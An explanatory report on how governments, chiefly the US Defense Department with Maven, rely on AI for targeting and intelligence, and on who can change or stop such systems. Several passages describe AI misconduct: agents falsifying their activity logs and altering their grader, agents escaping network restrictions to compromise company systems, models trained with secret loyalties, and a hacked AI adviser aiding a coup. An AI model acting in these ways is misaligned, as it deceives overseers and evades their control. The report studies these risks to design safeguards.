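# Trusting AI in critical national decisions and holding its builders to account

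## What governments are entrusting to AI, and to whom

Governments now use artificial intelligence in security-critical decisions, meaning decisions on force, intelligence, policing or vital services in which an error can lead to deaths or loss of liberty. Most of the tools are decision-support systems, in which software gathers, ranks or recommends and a person formally decides. The best-documented user is the United States Department of Defense (DoD), which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. Its best-documented tool is the Maven Smart System. Private companies build much of this software, so a fairly small number of company employees and government officials decide how it behaves and where soldiers and analysts rely on it.

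### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 to bring AI to soldiers and analysts, when drones were recording far more video than anyone could watch. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, took over and remains the main contractor. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Maven puts drone video, satellite images, radar, signals intelligence and documents on a single map. At US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models, which are trained to recognise objects in pictures, draw a yellow box around a possible target. When the user selects the box, an algorithm proposes and ranks weapons that could reach the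 target. The user compares them by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the effect.

Maven has made targeting much faster. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the output of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff. During the war with Iran in 2026, Maven helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, who gave a longer-run figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days. That averages about one every four minutes, but many teams worked at once, so the average does not show how long anyone looked at each target. All of these figures measure volume or speed. CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss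 of rigour, but gives no error rate to support this.

Use of Maven has spread quickly. A second official told the same conference that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. In March the deputy secretary of defense, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it a settled place in the budget. Every US combatant command already had it by then, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). NATO uses it too, and in November 2026 Poland signed a five-year contract worth about $300 million, according to Calea Europeană's *Ar fi stupid să nu-l folosim*.

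### How language models reached classified networks

The newer part of Maven is its large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to answer questions and draft documents. In Maven, they let analysts question the system in plain English, search for patterns across thousands of detections and ask for possible courses of action. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that officials estimate Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day.

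In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced a partnership that made Anthropic's model, Claude, available inside Palantir's AI platform on Amazon's cloud. The environment was accredited for Impact Level 6, which covers information up to "secret". Scientific American describes Claude as, by public accounts, the first large language model to operate inside classified systems. In July 2025 DoD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). All four make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The stated aim was "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of steps rather than only answering a question.

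The next round of agreements included more companies. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, released on 1 May 2026, lists SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. They may deploy their AI at Impact Levels 6 and 7 for "lawful operational use". Anthropic is not on the list because it had fallen out with the department over limits on what the military may do with Claude. CSIS could not establish which company's model, if any, would replace Claude in Maven, so even well-informed outsiders may not know whose model the department's flagship system uses.

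The department's total use of AI is harder to measure. Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, that there were 378 uses as of February 2026, according to GAO's October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*. That count depends on what the department's own parts chose to report, because DoD is exempt from the inventory of AI uses that other agencies must submit, as an earlier GAO review notes. The count also does not measure scale or importance, because a "use case" is a scenario, and a tool with 100,000 users can count once, the same as an experiment in one office. Outside the classified networks, more than 1.3 million personnel had tried the department's general AI platform, GenAI.mil, within five months of its launch.

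### What sets a model's behaviour

A developer is the company that trains a model and can change how it behaves. Instead of writing a rule for each answer, it runs enormous quantities of text through a network of billions of adjustable numbers, and repeatedly adjusts them so that the network gets better at predicting the next word. Further training rewards some kinds of answer over others, and the developer's staff choose the examples and the standard. In this stage the model picks up its tendency to refuse certain requests, to hedge or to sound certain. Nobody can yet reliably identify these tendencies by inspecting the numbers, which is why testing matters so much.

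A developer may train a separate version of its model for government customers. Anthropic said in July 2025 that it had custom-built its Claude Gov models for national security customers and would develop prototypes further trained on Department of Defense data. A US federal appeals court has since treated training as a form of control over the product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that in September 2026 the court held, by two votes to one, that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude within the meaning of a procurement statute by training it not to perform certain tasks, whatever the motive.

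A second point of control is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the surrounding software places ahead of every question, usually out of the user's sight. Anyone with access to it can rewrite it in minutes, without retraining the model. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon aims to bolster national security with major investments* (2025) noted that xAI's chatbot Grok had been in the news for promoting Nazi ideology shortly before the company received its Pentagon award. xAI blamed changes to the code and instructions around the model rather than the model itself.

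Filters, which come last, are separate programs that inspect questions going in or answers coming out and block some of them. Whoever runs the filters can tighten them, loosen them or switch them off.

Suppose an analyst asks an AI model which of five vehicles near a depot is probably a missile launcher. Training largely determines which vehicle the model names. A line in the system prompt might make it give one firm answer without the caveats it would otherwise include, and a filter might withhold the answer. The analyst sees only the resulting text and can't tell from it which of these influences shaped it.

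### One recommendation, from developer to minister

Suppose a language model answers that the third vehicle is a launcher and that a drone twelve minutes away can hit it. The model's developer shaped that answer months earlier and says it will never see it. According to AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026), Anthropic's head of public sector told a court that its staff cannot read military users' prompts or log in to a DoD system, and that updates need approval from the government and the cloud provider. Anthropic had an interest in saying this because it was in litigation, but the government later abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's legal summary, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The judges relied on the model's original training and the possibility of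 future updates. A different developer may have built the computer-vision model that draws the yellow box around the vehicle. From 2022, a government body, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, handled the production of Maven's computer-vision models.

The next party is the integrator, the company that builds a model into a government system. Palantir connects the data feeds, supplies the language models through its platform and builds the operator's screen. It can therefore affect which options appear first and whether doubtful detections are marked as doubtful. Public sources are less clear about how much Palantir's staff see of live operations. In a message relayed by The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*, the Marine Corps calls Maven government-owned and contractor-operated, with data that belongs to DoD. "Contractor-operated" suggests that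 Palantir is closer to daily use than the model's developer is.

The operator, the official or soldier who uses the output, sees the box, the sentence and the ranked weapons. Operators can reject the label, go back to the video or ask a colleague, but they cannot alter the model and will rarely know what data it was trained on. Their commander sees the same live map and can decide what counts as a valid target, how much checking each one needs and how many the unit should strike in a day. That daily number largely determines how long the operator has for each target. The map cannot show the commander when the software has mislabelled a target and a tired operator has accepted the label.

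Ministers see briefings and totals but almost never individual AI recommendations. They do, however, have powers over suppliers that no one below them has. After Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, the Defense Department's chief information officer ordered all the company's products removed from the department's systems within 180 days. Even this power takes effect slowly. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the department's AI work, admitted that it had been "single-threaded" on one vendor and could not easily switch to other models.

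A government that buys a system from abroad is further removed from the people who build it. Poland's defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, said that all access keys, servers and information would remain exclusively with the Polish armed forces. That settles who holds the data, but not who will write the next version of the software or who trained the models inside it. Polish officials cannot summon those people as easily as they could summon a Polish officer. So the people with the most influence over a system's behaviour tend to see the least of its use, and those who see it in use can do little more than accept or refuse its output.

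### Trust and accountability

Trust is an attitude of the person who relies on someone or something, while trustworthiness is a quality of whatever they rely on. The British philosopher Onora O'Neill has emphasised this distinction since her 2002 Reith Lectures, and in later work she breaks trustworthiness down into competence, honesty and reliability. People trust swindlers and distrust honest officials, so she thinks the goal should be to trust only what deserves it, rather than to increase trust in general. Similarly, warranted trust in a system is reliance that matches the evidence of how well it performs the task at hand. A good record at summarising reports is very weak evidence that a system can identify launchers.

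DoD's 2022 Responsible AI strategy, as GAO describes it, treats trust as a way to overcome hesitancy and so speed up adoption. But hesitancy is sometimes correct, and without people who can judge the product, an agency can't tell when. ExecutiveGov reports that officials across government told GAO they have limited access to technical experts who can evaluate vendors' proposals and the performance of AI systems.

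Accountability concerns people. In a 2007 article, the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens defined it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Every part is necessary, so a press conference without consequences is not accountability, and neither is a dismissal without an explanation. Accountability also differs from control, which is the ability of identifiable people to detect a problem, challenge a decision, stop the system and reverse its effects. An engineer who has control may answer to nobody, and a minister may have to answer to parliament for software that he or she cannot correct.

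Palantir's UK head, Louis Mosley, has said that military organisations, not the company, are accountable for Maven's use in combat, according to TechBriefly's *U.S. Defense Department formalizes Palantir’s Maven system* (2026). That position is defensible for the decision to strike, but under Bovens's definition it leaves no forum for Palantir's own choices about ranking and display unless DoD acts as one. DoD must itself answer to Congress. In a letter of 6 July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked Hegseth for the text of the eight May agreements, the process by which DoD validates AI-generated targeting information, and the tests it uses to compare models. She wrote that the department had told Congress nothing about the contracts beyond "lawful operational use", and that it cited only the quantity of use as proof of success. Warren is a critic of the administration, but the May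 release largely supports her claim about the proof of success. It gives the numbers of users, prompts and agents and says that many tasks now take days instead of months, but it includes nothing on accuracy. Pentagon officials have also boasted of using GenAI.mil to generate reports to Congress, according to TechRadar's *‘Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can'*, though staff are supposed to review what they submit.

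These uses of AI raise two worries. The system may be wrong, for example by mistaking a bus for a launcher or a building's old use for its present one. The Iran war included a strike on a school in Minab, whatever part software played in it. The people who control the system may also escape any check, because the contract is secret, the training is private and no outside body can compel an answer. Solving one problem does not solve the other, since a model could identify launchers flawlessly while a handful of people decided, unobserved, whose vehicles it should look for, and a fully transparent chain of command could still be relying on a bad detector.

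Anyone who must approve or oversee an AI system used in critical national decisions has to find out who can change or stop it, settle which decisions it may inform, and write those limits into the contract. The system has to be tested before use and monitored once it is in use. Human approval has to remain meaningful under operational pressure, outside bodies need the power to inspect the system, and someone must be held accountable when people are harmed.

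## Finding out who can change or stop the system

An official who has to approve an AI system needs to know who can change it and who can stop it. A control map of the system lists every part that affects its behaviour, the people who can alter each part, how many of them must agree, and who can switch the system off. This information is spread across several organisations. The developer's staff know who can retrain the model, the integrator's staff know who can edit its instructions, and the ministry's own IT department issues the user accounts.

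In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose that AI laboratories publish something similar, which they call a governance map. It would name the holder of each power, the people who can override that holder, and the body that must be told about any override. They wrote mainly about laboratories but want ministries and armed forces to answer the same questions. They also stress that a working off switch is useful only if somebody has the information, authority, independence and time to use it.

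### Drawing up the map

The system from the earlier example labels a vehicle as a missile launcher and recommends a drone to hit it. A ministry's first draft of the map for it might look like this. All the entries are invented.

| Part | Who can change it | How many must agree | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) | Five engineers at the developer | One | The developer's chief executive |
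| System prompt | Eight engineers at the integrator | One | The integrator's programme manager |
| Filters | The cloud provider's security team | Two | Unknown |
| Data feeds | The ministry's data office | One | The head of that office |
| User accounts and permissions | Two administrators at the ministry | One | The chief information officer |
| Rules on what counts as a valid target | The commander | One | The minister |
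| Switching the system off | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The last row is the most urgent problem, followed by the rows where one engineer can act alone. To fill in the second column, it is better to ask each supplier for a list of the accounts that can write to the weights, the prompt and the filters, and to count them, than to rely on job descriptions. That list may include contractors who kept their access after a project ended. It should also include administrators who can't edit the prompt but could give themselves permission to, because anyone who can grant a permission in effect holds the power it covers.

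The finished map needs more than one row for stopping the system. An operator can reject a single recommendation in seconds, but disabling the launcher label, cutting off the language model and dropping the supplier are separate acts that probably fall to different people. For each act, the map needs to show who can do it, how long it should take and what the unit will use instead. An officer with no replacement for a tool will hesitate to switch it off, and the Pentagon has already admitted that it was "single-threaded" on one AI vendor. For strikes, which can't be undone, the power to stop the system is only useful if someone can exercise it before the weapon is released.

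Rosenbacke and colleagues give four tests for whether an answer about control has any value. It must name a person, rather than a committee or a job title, and give the date on which the arrangement took or will take effect. It must contain a number that someone else could measure, such as how many decisions staff challenged and how many changed as a result. Finally, it must describe a stop that somebody has used, or has tested under independent observation. If nobody has done either, a plain admission of that also passes, and they prefer it to a description of a process.

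"We can shut the system down at any time" fails all four tests. A passing answer would be that a named colonel has had authority to suspend the system at one headquarters since 1 March, and that she did so in eleven minutes during an observed drill on 9 June. The number of past stops is hard to interpret because many stops could mean either vigilant supervisors or a badly built system. The number of decisions that changed after a challenge is more informative.

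The order to remove Anthropic's products from the Defense Department's systems meets this standard fairly well, because it has an identifiable issuer, a date and a limit of 180 days. But it followed a dispute over permitted uses and removed all of one supplier's products, so it doesn't show that anyone could suspend a faulty target detector in an afternoon.

AI agents need their own entries because they keep carrying out an instruction without further prompting, and can go on running after the person who set them up has changed jobs. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each agent have a named owner, a one-line statement of purpose written by that owner, only the permissions that purpose requires, and a date on which it shuts down unless someone renews it. They cite a 2026 survey in which 82 per cent of organisations had found unapproved agents running, though they call it rough and a vendor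 of control tools commissioned it. A separate program should also record what each agent does. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating falsified their own activity logs and altered the program that graded them.

Much of a military control map will have to be secret, since an attacker could use it to work out whom to bribe. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that the content of decision records may be secret, but not their existence, so a legislature could at least learn that a record exists and who owned the decision. Naming people also has a drawback, because an official who fears personal blame may choose whatever is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge how a decision was made rather than its outcome.

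Nobody has tried their scheme on a frontier laboratory or a weapons programme. The fifty precedents they list, from football referees to bank supervisors, illustrate the idea but don't show that it will work for AI. Three of the four authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions. Still, the tests take little effort to apply, and an approving official loses little by asking for a name and a date.

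### Two cases in which one person could act alone

At about 3:15 in the morning of 14 May 2025, somebody at xAI changed the system prompt that Grok used on the social network X. Grok then began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies to unrelated questions, including one about baseball. The next day, xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process, but it did not name the person responsible. That February, users had found an instruction in the prompt to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, who controls xAI, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added it without asking.

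After the May incident, xAI said it would publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. Only the compulsory review affects how many people must agree to a change. Publishing the prompts helps outsiders notice a change if the published prompt is the one in use, but a ministry can't rely on this for a classified system. Monitoring shortens the time before somebody reacts.

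None of this prevented Grok from promoting Nazi ideology that July, after an update to the surrounding code that xAI said was live for 16 hours. A control map that covered only the prompt would have missed this way of changing Grok's behavior.

One engineer can also have great influence without evading any review. In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia joined the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, and built a tool to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica obtained the code and described it that June in *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts*. The tool used a language model to classify each contract as "munchable" or not from roughly its first 10,000 characters. The model had to judge whether the department's own staff could do the work, although it had almost no information about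 them.

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It also valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Lavingia told ProPublica's reporters, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." The reporters found at least two dozen flagged contracts that the department had since cancelled, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. This does not prove that officials cancelled them because of the tool.

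A control map would have listed his name beside the choice of model, the instructions and the selection of text, with a "one" in the next column each time. That is worrying even if he acted in good faith. A colleague who opened a few of the supposed $34 million contracts would probably have caught the error before the list reached anyone with the power to cancel them.

### Requiring two people to agree

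The two-person rule is an old way to prevent one person from acting alone. The US Air Force applies it to nuclear weapons, where two officers must turn keys at the same moment and the keys are too far apart for one person to reach both. Banks have a version in which the employee who enters a payment cannot approve it. For an AI model, the equivalent is a system that installs new weights or a new prompt only after a second authorised person approves them.

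To illustrate the rule's value, suppose that each of the five engineers in the table can alter the model alone, and that each has a 1 per cent chance in any year of being bribed, coerced or disloyal. The chance that all five stay honest that year is 0.99⁵, or 95.1 per cent, so the chance that at least one is compromised is 4.9 per cent.

If two engineers must act together, an attacker needs at least two of the five. To find that chance, subtract from one both the probability that nobody is compromised and the probability that exactly one is:

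1 − 0.99⁵ − (5 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴) ≈ 0.00098

That is about 0.1 per cent, or one-fiftieth of the risk under the one-person arrangement. The benefit shrinks when individuals are less reliable. If each engineer had a 5 per cent chance of being compromised, the risk would be 22.6 per cent under the one-person arrangement and 2.3 per cent under the two-person one, only a tenfold reduction.

The rule also weakens over time. If compromised engineers stay in their posts undetected, each of the five has a 9.6 per cent chance of being compromised within ten years, and the chance that at least two are is about 7.5 per cent. The protection therefore also depends on repeated vetting and rotation.

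A rule that makes the system harder to change should not make it harder to stop. Before a rocket launch, controllers ask every station in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. Copying this for a military system would be risky. If any of the same five engineers could switch the system off alone, there would be a 4.9 per cent chance each year that someone with that power was compromised, perhaps in the middle of a battle. A sensible compromise is to let one person stop the system briefly and require somebody else to extend the stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest something similar for laboratories, with an independent body deciding whether to extend the stop.

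All these calculations assume that the engineers are compromised independently, but they usually share a boss. Suppose that the head of engineering also has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised, and that the five do what he tells them. The yearly risk under the two-person rule is then about 1.1 per cent, eleven times the earlier figure. Requiring three signatures lowers the risk only to about 1 per cent, because he can order three engineers to sign.

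Some engineers would refuse such an order, but refusal alone helps less than one might expect. If each of the five has an even chance of complying, a superior who asks all of them has an 81 per cent chance of finding at least two who will. The odds would change if an engineer who refused also reported the request to someone outside the superior's control and kept their job. On Toyota's production lines, any worker could pull a cord to stop the factory, and managers were not allowed to punish them for it.

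It also helps to choose the second signatory from another organisation. Anthropic says that updates to the Claude models in military systems already need approval from the government and the cloud provider, so an order from the company's chief executive would not be enough. Even with two signatories, the approvals may not be independent. An intruder with one stolen administrator account might be able to approve a change twice under two names. If two reviewers both rely on the same AI model to judge whether some code is safe, they are in effect giving a single opinion.

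### How AI could remove the need for willing staff

A superior who wants to misuse an organisation needs enough people to obey. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this need. They wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on the seizure of a whole state, for Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI. They consider company executives, heads of state and military officials the most likely to attempt such a seizure.

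Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse to obey. In an AXRP interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains why a coup can still succeed with a minority of the armed forces. He draws on *Seizing Power* by Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting each other and to end up on the winning side. The plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce that they have already won, a claim that becomes true if nobody contradicts it. Davidson thinks 10 per cent of the forces could be enough if the other 90 per cent did nothing.

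AI staff could also be openly loyal to one leader. A president might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, much as the law requires of soldiers. The developer might train the robots to follow both the law and the president without specifying which comes first. In a constitutional crisis, the robots would lack a soldier's reluctance to fire on fellow citizens. A leader could also replace civil servants with loyal AI, including those whose job is to check the executive.

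Scrutiny might prevent an open arrangement of that kind, but it might miss a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition built into a model to favour one person or group. If AI systems had replaced a company's human researchers, an executive could order those systems to build a secret loyalty into the next model. That model could pass the loyalty on to its successors, until one of them ended up in military equipment. By the time a defence ministry inspected the equipment, the tampering might have happened several model generations earlier.

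The third danger is exclusive access. Suppose one company's AI becomes better than any human team at hacking, political strategy or weapons design, and only a few people can use the full version. They could break into military systems, or design weapons without employing anyone who might expose them. These dangers reinforce each other, because a person with exclusive access to the AI that is best at AI research is well placed to hide a loyalty that nobody else can find.

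#### Which premises have come closer

Forethought says all three dangers require AI well beyond what existed in April 2025. Loyal staff and secret loyalties also require governments and armies to deploy such systems widely. At the time, it described deception by AI as basic and easy to discover, and thought planting a secret loyalty in a prominent model without colleagues noticing would be very difficult.

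Researchers have since demonstrated secret loyalties in the laboratory. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, says researchers can already train them into models whose weights are public, and that auditors who see only the questions and answers miss some of them. Dave Banerjee, in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), cites two experiments in which the planted loyalty worked as intended and did not affect other behaviour. He thinks developers can already make models loyal in this sense, or nearly can. He is less certain that the models could hide it, since developers can monitor a model's written reasoning and all its communication channels.

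The conference paper also mentions a frontier model in public use that regularly looked up one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The description fits Grok 4. In July 2025, users found it searching for Musk's opinions. xAI said the model had inferred on its own that it should agree with the company. If so, nobody deliberately built in that loyalty. It also wasn't very secret, because Grok displayed its searches.

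The hacking premise is also closer to being true. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's training and evaluation systems got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, no human directed the individual steps, which implies that no executive was directing the attack. The incident therefore shows that AI's hacking ability is growing, but not that a small group could use it to take power. Military networks should also be harder to compromise.

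In another Forethought scenario, most officers come to rely on one AI adviser, and a few plotters hack it so that it tells everyone the army already supports the coup. By Singh's logic, the hacked adviser would do the job of a captured radio station very well, by convincing officers that the coup will succeed. This is easier to imagine now than it was in 2025, because Maven has more than 100,000 users. But those users can still call or talk to colleagues, and nothing suggests that they would take political direction from Maven.

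Banerjee expects the automation of AI research to be the earliest point at which a secret loyalty could lead to catastrophe, because a disloyal model could then shape its successors. AI already does a growing share of the work of building AI, but people still direct that work. Robots that can fully replace soldiers are further away, and Banerjee thinks they may take a long time.

#### What critics answer

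An interviewer for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, suggested to Hadshar that ordinary checks and balances might prevent all this, and that the argument might need extreme assumptions about how quickly AI will improve itself. The second doubt most weakens the worry about exclusive access, since a gap of a few months between companies matters much less if progress is steady. It weakens the worry about openly loyal systems less, because a president could demand obedient military robots even if there were five equally good suppliers. Davidson thinks current law might allow that.

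The people who most need restraining may also simply remove the safeguards, as 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* acknowledges. Forethought replies that some safeguards are hard for anyone to remove alone. For example, a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service. The dispute with Anthropic suggests that this protection is weaker than it sounds, because the US government could not rewrite Anthropic's terms but could exclude the company and sign with others. Forethought also argues, more persuasively, that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so even removable safeguards would reduce the number of attempts.

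Readers of the online summary *AI-enabled coups* suggested that leaders who believed its warning might put their own allies in charge of AI laboratories. That would be a natural political reaction, and it is a good reason to check who appoints the second signatory. Another reader feared outside hackers as much as insiders, because an intruder who impersonated a trusted official would gain that official's powers.

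A harder objection in the same discussion is that preventing human coups might do more harm than good. This would be so if a coup were only a tenth as bad as AI systems seizing power for themselves, and also ended the race that makes such a seizure likely. The authors answer that anyone who staged a coup with AI would have to trust the systems completely, which would give a disloyal system the opportunity to take power. They concede that some safeguards against coups could increase the risk of an AI takeover, and they recommend judging each measure separately. Audits for hidden objectives, for example, help against both dangers.

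Banerjee is more optimistic about defending against secret loyalties than against AI that develops bad aims by accident. Someone has to plant a secret loyalty, so defenders can rehearse the attack and learn what traces it leaves. They can also watch the messages that people send to automated researchers, which are easier to understand than the researchers' output. Defenders have few plausible beneficiaries to test for, perhaps 25 at high priority and up to 2,000 counting all technical insiders. Catching a culprit also makes it much harder for that person to try again. A loyalty planted at one company is unlikely to exist at another, so models from different companies can check each other's work. But he thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead, which would leave no comparable models to check its models' work.

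#### Measures for the people at the top

Several of the precautions in the Forethought report also guard against ordinary bribery and carelessness, so an official can ask for them without believing that a coup is likely. Different teams should control different stages of a model's development, and more than one person should review all the code. Anyone who wants to use a version of the model without its safety training, including the chief executive, should need permission from several people. The company should log such use, and senior staff should not be able to switch the logging off.

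The developer should also compute a digital fingerprint of the weights as soon as training ends, and store copies in several safe places. A later mismatch would show that someone had altered the model, but the fingerprint can't reveal a loyalty that was already present when training ended. This is partly why the authors want governments to buy from several suppliers. For autonomous weapons, they propose dividing command so that no one person controls enough weapons to stage a coup, and adding a remote off switch that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

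These measures change the last column of the control map. In the invented draft, the developer's chief executive can overrule all five engineers. A two-person rule for the engineers therefore doesn't restrain the chief executive, who is best placed to abuse the system, unless someone outside the company must also agree.

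## Deciding which decisions AI may inform

Once officials know who can change or stop a system, they next have to decide what people may use it for. They should approve specific uses rather than whole products, because the same language model can translate newspapers in one office and help choose targets in another.

In spring 2026 an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly identified a Chinese ship as carrying components for nuclear weapons, and US forces nearly boarded it. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* attributes this account to the Defense Department. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, said public reports suggested an analyst had used a chatbot to help write the report. The chatbot wasn't a targeting tool, and Lynch thought the analyst probably shouldn't have used it that way. General permission to use the chatbot would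 have covered what the analyst did, but permission to use it for "drafting text from sources the analyst has read" might not have.

### Sorting the uses

It helps if officials first describe each use in a sentence that names the output, the person who will act on it and the action. "The model labels vehicles in drone video, and a watch officer decides whether to strike them" is specific enough to judge, while "AI supports targeting" is not. Officials can then ask four questions about the use.

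The first question is how bad the worst plausible error would be. The answer should cover both false labels, which can kill bystanders, and missed launchers, which can kill soldiers.

The second consideration is whether anyone could undo the error and would notice it in time. A mistaken watchlist entry takes a minute to delete, but the agency can't give back the month somebody spent in detention because of it.

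The next considerations are how long a person can still stop the action after the AI produces its output, and what harm waiting could do. In the earlier example, the analyst can keep checking during the drone's twelve-minute flight, as long as somebody can still call off the strike.

Finally, the official should ask whether a person can check the output against evidence that the model neither produced nor selected. The raw video counts as such evidence, but the same model's answer when asked if it is sure does not, and neither does a second report that relied on the first.

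Here is how some invented cases might come out:

| Use | Worst plausible error | Can anyone undo it? | Time to check | Evidence to check against | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting intercepted messages by language | An analyst reads a message late | Mostly | Hours | The original message | Allow alone |
| Summarising reports for a minister | The minister acts on a false claim | Sometimes | Hours | The reports themselves | Allow as advice |
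| Labelling a vehicle as a launcher before a strike | Civilians die | No | Twelve minutes | Raw video, a second sensor | Allow with approval |
| Shooting down a missile that is approaching a ship | The ship hits a friendly aircraft | No | Seconds | Almost none | Allow alone, within narrow limits |
| Recommending a nuclear launch | Millions die | No | Minutes | Very little | Forbid |

How cautious to be depends mostly on how severe a mistake would be and whether it could be reversed. Whether a human approver could help depends on whether they have time and a way to check the model's output. If they have four seconds and can see only the model's own label, requiring their approval adds little protection, although it means someone can be blamed for a mistake.

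#### What speaks for each permission

A ban makes sense when an error would be catastrophic, nobody could check the output in time, and the government can manage without the tool. It is also easier to enforce than a conditional rule, because nobody has to interpret the conditions during a crisis. But the government loses whatever benefits the tool would have brought.

If the official allows a system only to advise, a person weighs its output against other sources and reaches their own conclusion. This keeps most of the benefit, but outsiders can't easily tell how much the advice influences the decision. *Killer AI is already here* (Mother Jones, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Hegseth, who told senators in May 2026 that "AI is not making lethal decisions". It also quotes his chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, who wrote a month later that xAI's Grok had enabled US forces to use more than 2,000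 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Both statements can be true, because a model can determine how fast a campaign moves without making any of the decisions.

Approval is a tighter arrangement, in which the system proposes a specific action and a person must accept it before anything happens. This is what officials usually mean by a "human in the loop". It works when the person has the time and evidence to say no, but works badly when they approve hundreds of proposals in a shift, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

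Letting a system act alone makes sense when its errors do little harm and can be reversed. It can also make sense when delay could kill people. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last 10 kilometres in about 33 seconds, which leaves a ship's crew little time to deliberate. People can still decide beforehand where the automatic defence may operate, what it may shoot at and how long it will stay on.

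The permission can also depend on whether the AI is stopping an action or allowing it. A commander might let software pause a strike without human approval, for example when it finds a school on the map, but require a person to approve every strike that goes ahead. A false alarm then usually causes some delay, which is much less harmful than a wrongful strike.

#### When delay costs lives

Armed forces have a serious argument for looser permissions. If a commander waits for a second confirmation, an enemy launcher may fire first. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, quote the Defense Department's January 2026 AI strategy, which says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment here means a system doesn't quite do what its users intend.

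People also make deadly mistakes without AI. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, argued in 2021 that AI could reduce civilian deaths by identifying targets better than people do. According to The Western Journal, he cited an analysis of cases in Afghanistan that attributed about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces to misidentification. If AI does identify targets better, refusing to use it would also kill civilians.

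Work's argument depends on comparing error rates, but the figures on Maven cover only volume and speed. His statistic shows that there is room for improvement, but not that any particular system achieves it. The argument from delay also applies much more to some targets than others. A launcher that is about to fire may leave two minutes to act, while a warehouse that has been on a target list for three weeks will still be there later that day. An official can ask a unit to sort its past strikes by how long each target would have remained available. Only the strikes with short windows support a faster procedure, and the slower one can stay in place for the rest.

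### The American lists of October 2024

The Biden administration's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) lists prohibited uses of AI in national security systems and, separately, "high-impact" uses that need extra safeguards.

Several prohibitions protect civil liberties. Agencies may not use AI to track people solely because they exercise constitutional rights, to unlawfully suppress free speech or access to a lawyer, or to unlawfully discriminate by race, sex, religion and similar traits. They may not infer someone's religion, sexual orientation or politics from biometric data alone. They also may not let AI make the final decision on anyone's immigration status, or use it to read people's emotions without a lawful and justified reason.

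The other restrictions concern intelligence and force. Agencies may not circulate intelligence based solely on AI output without warning readers. They may not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. They may not remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

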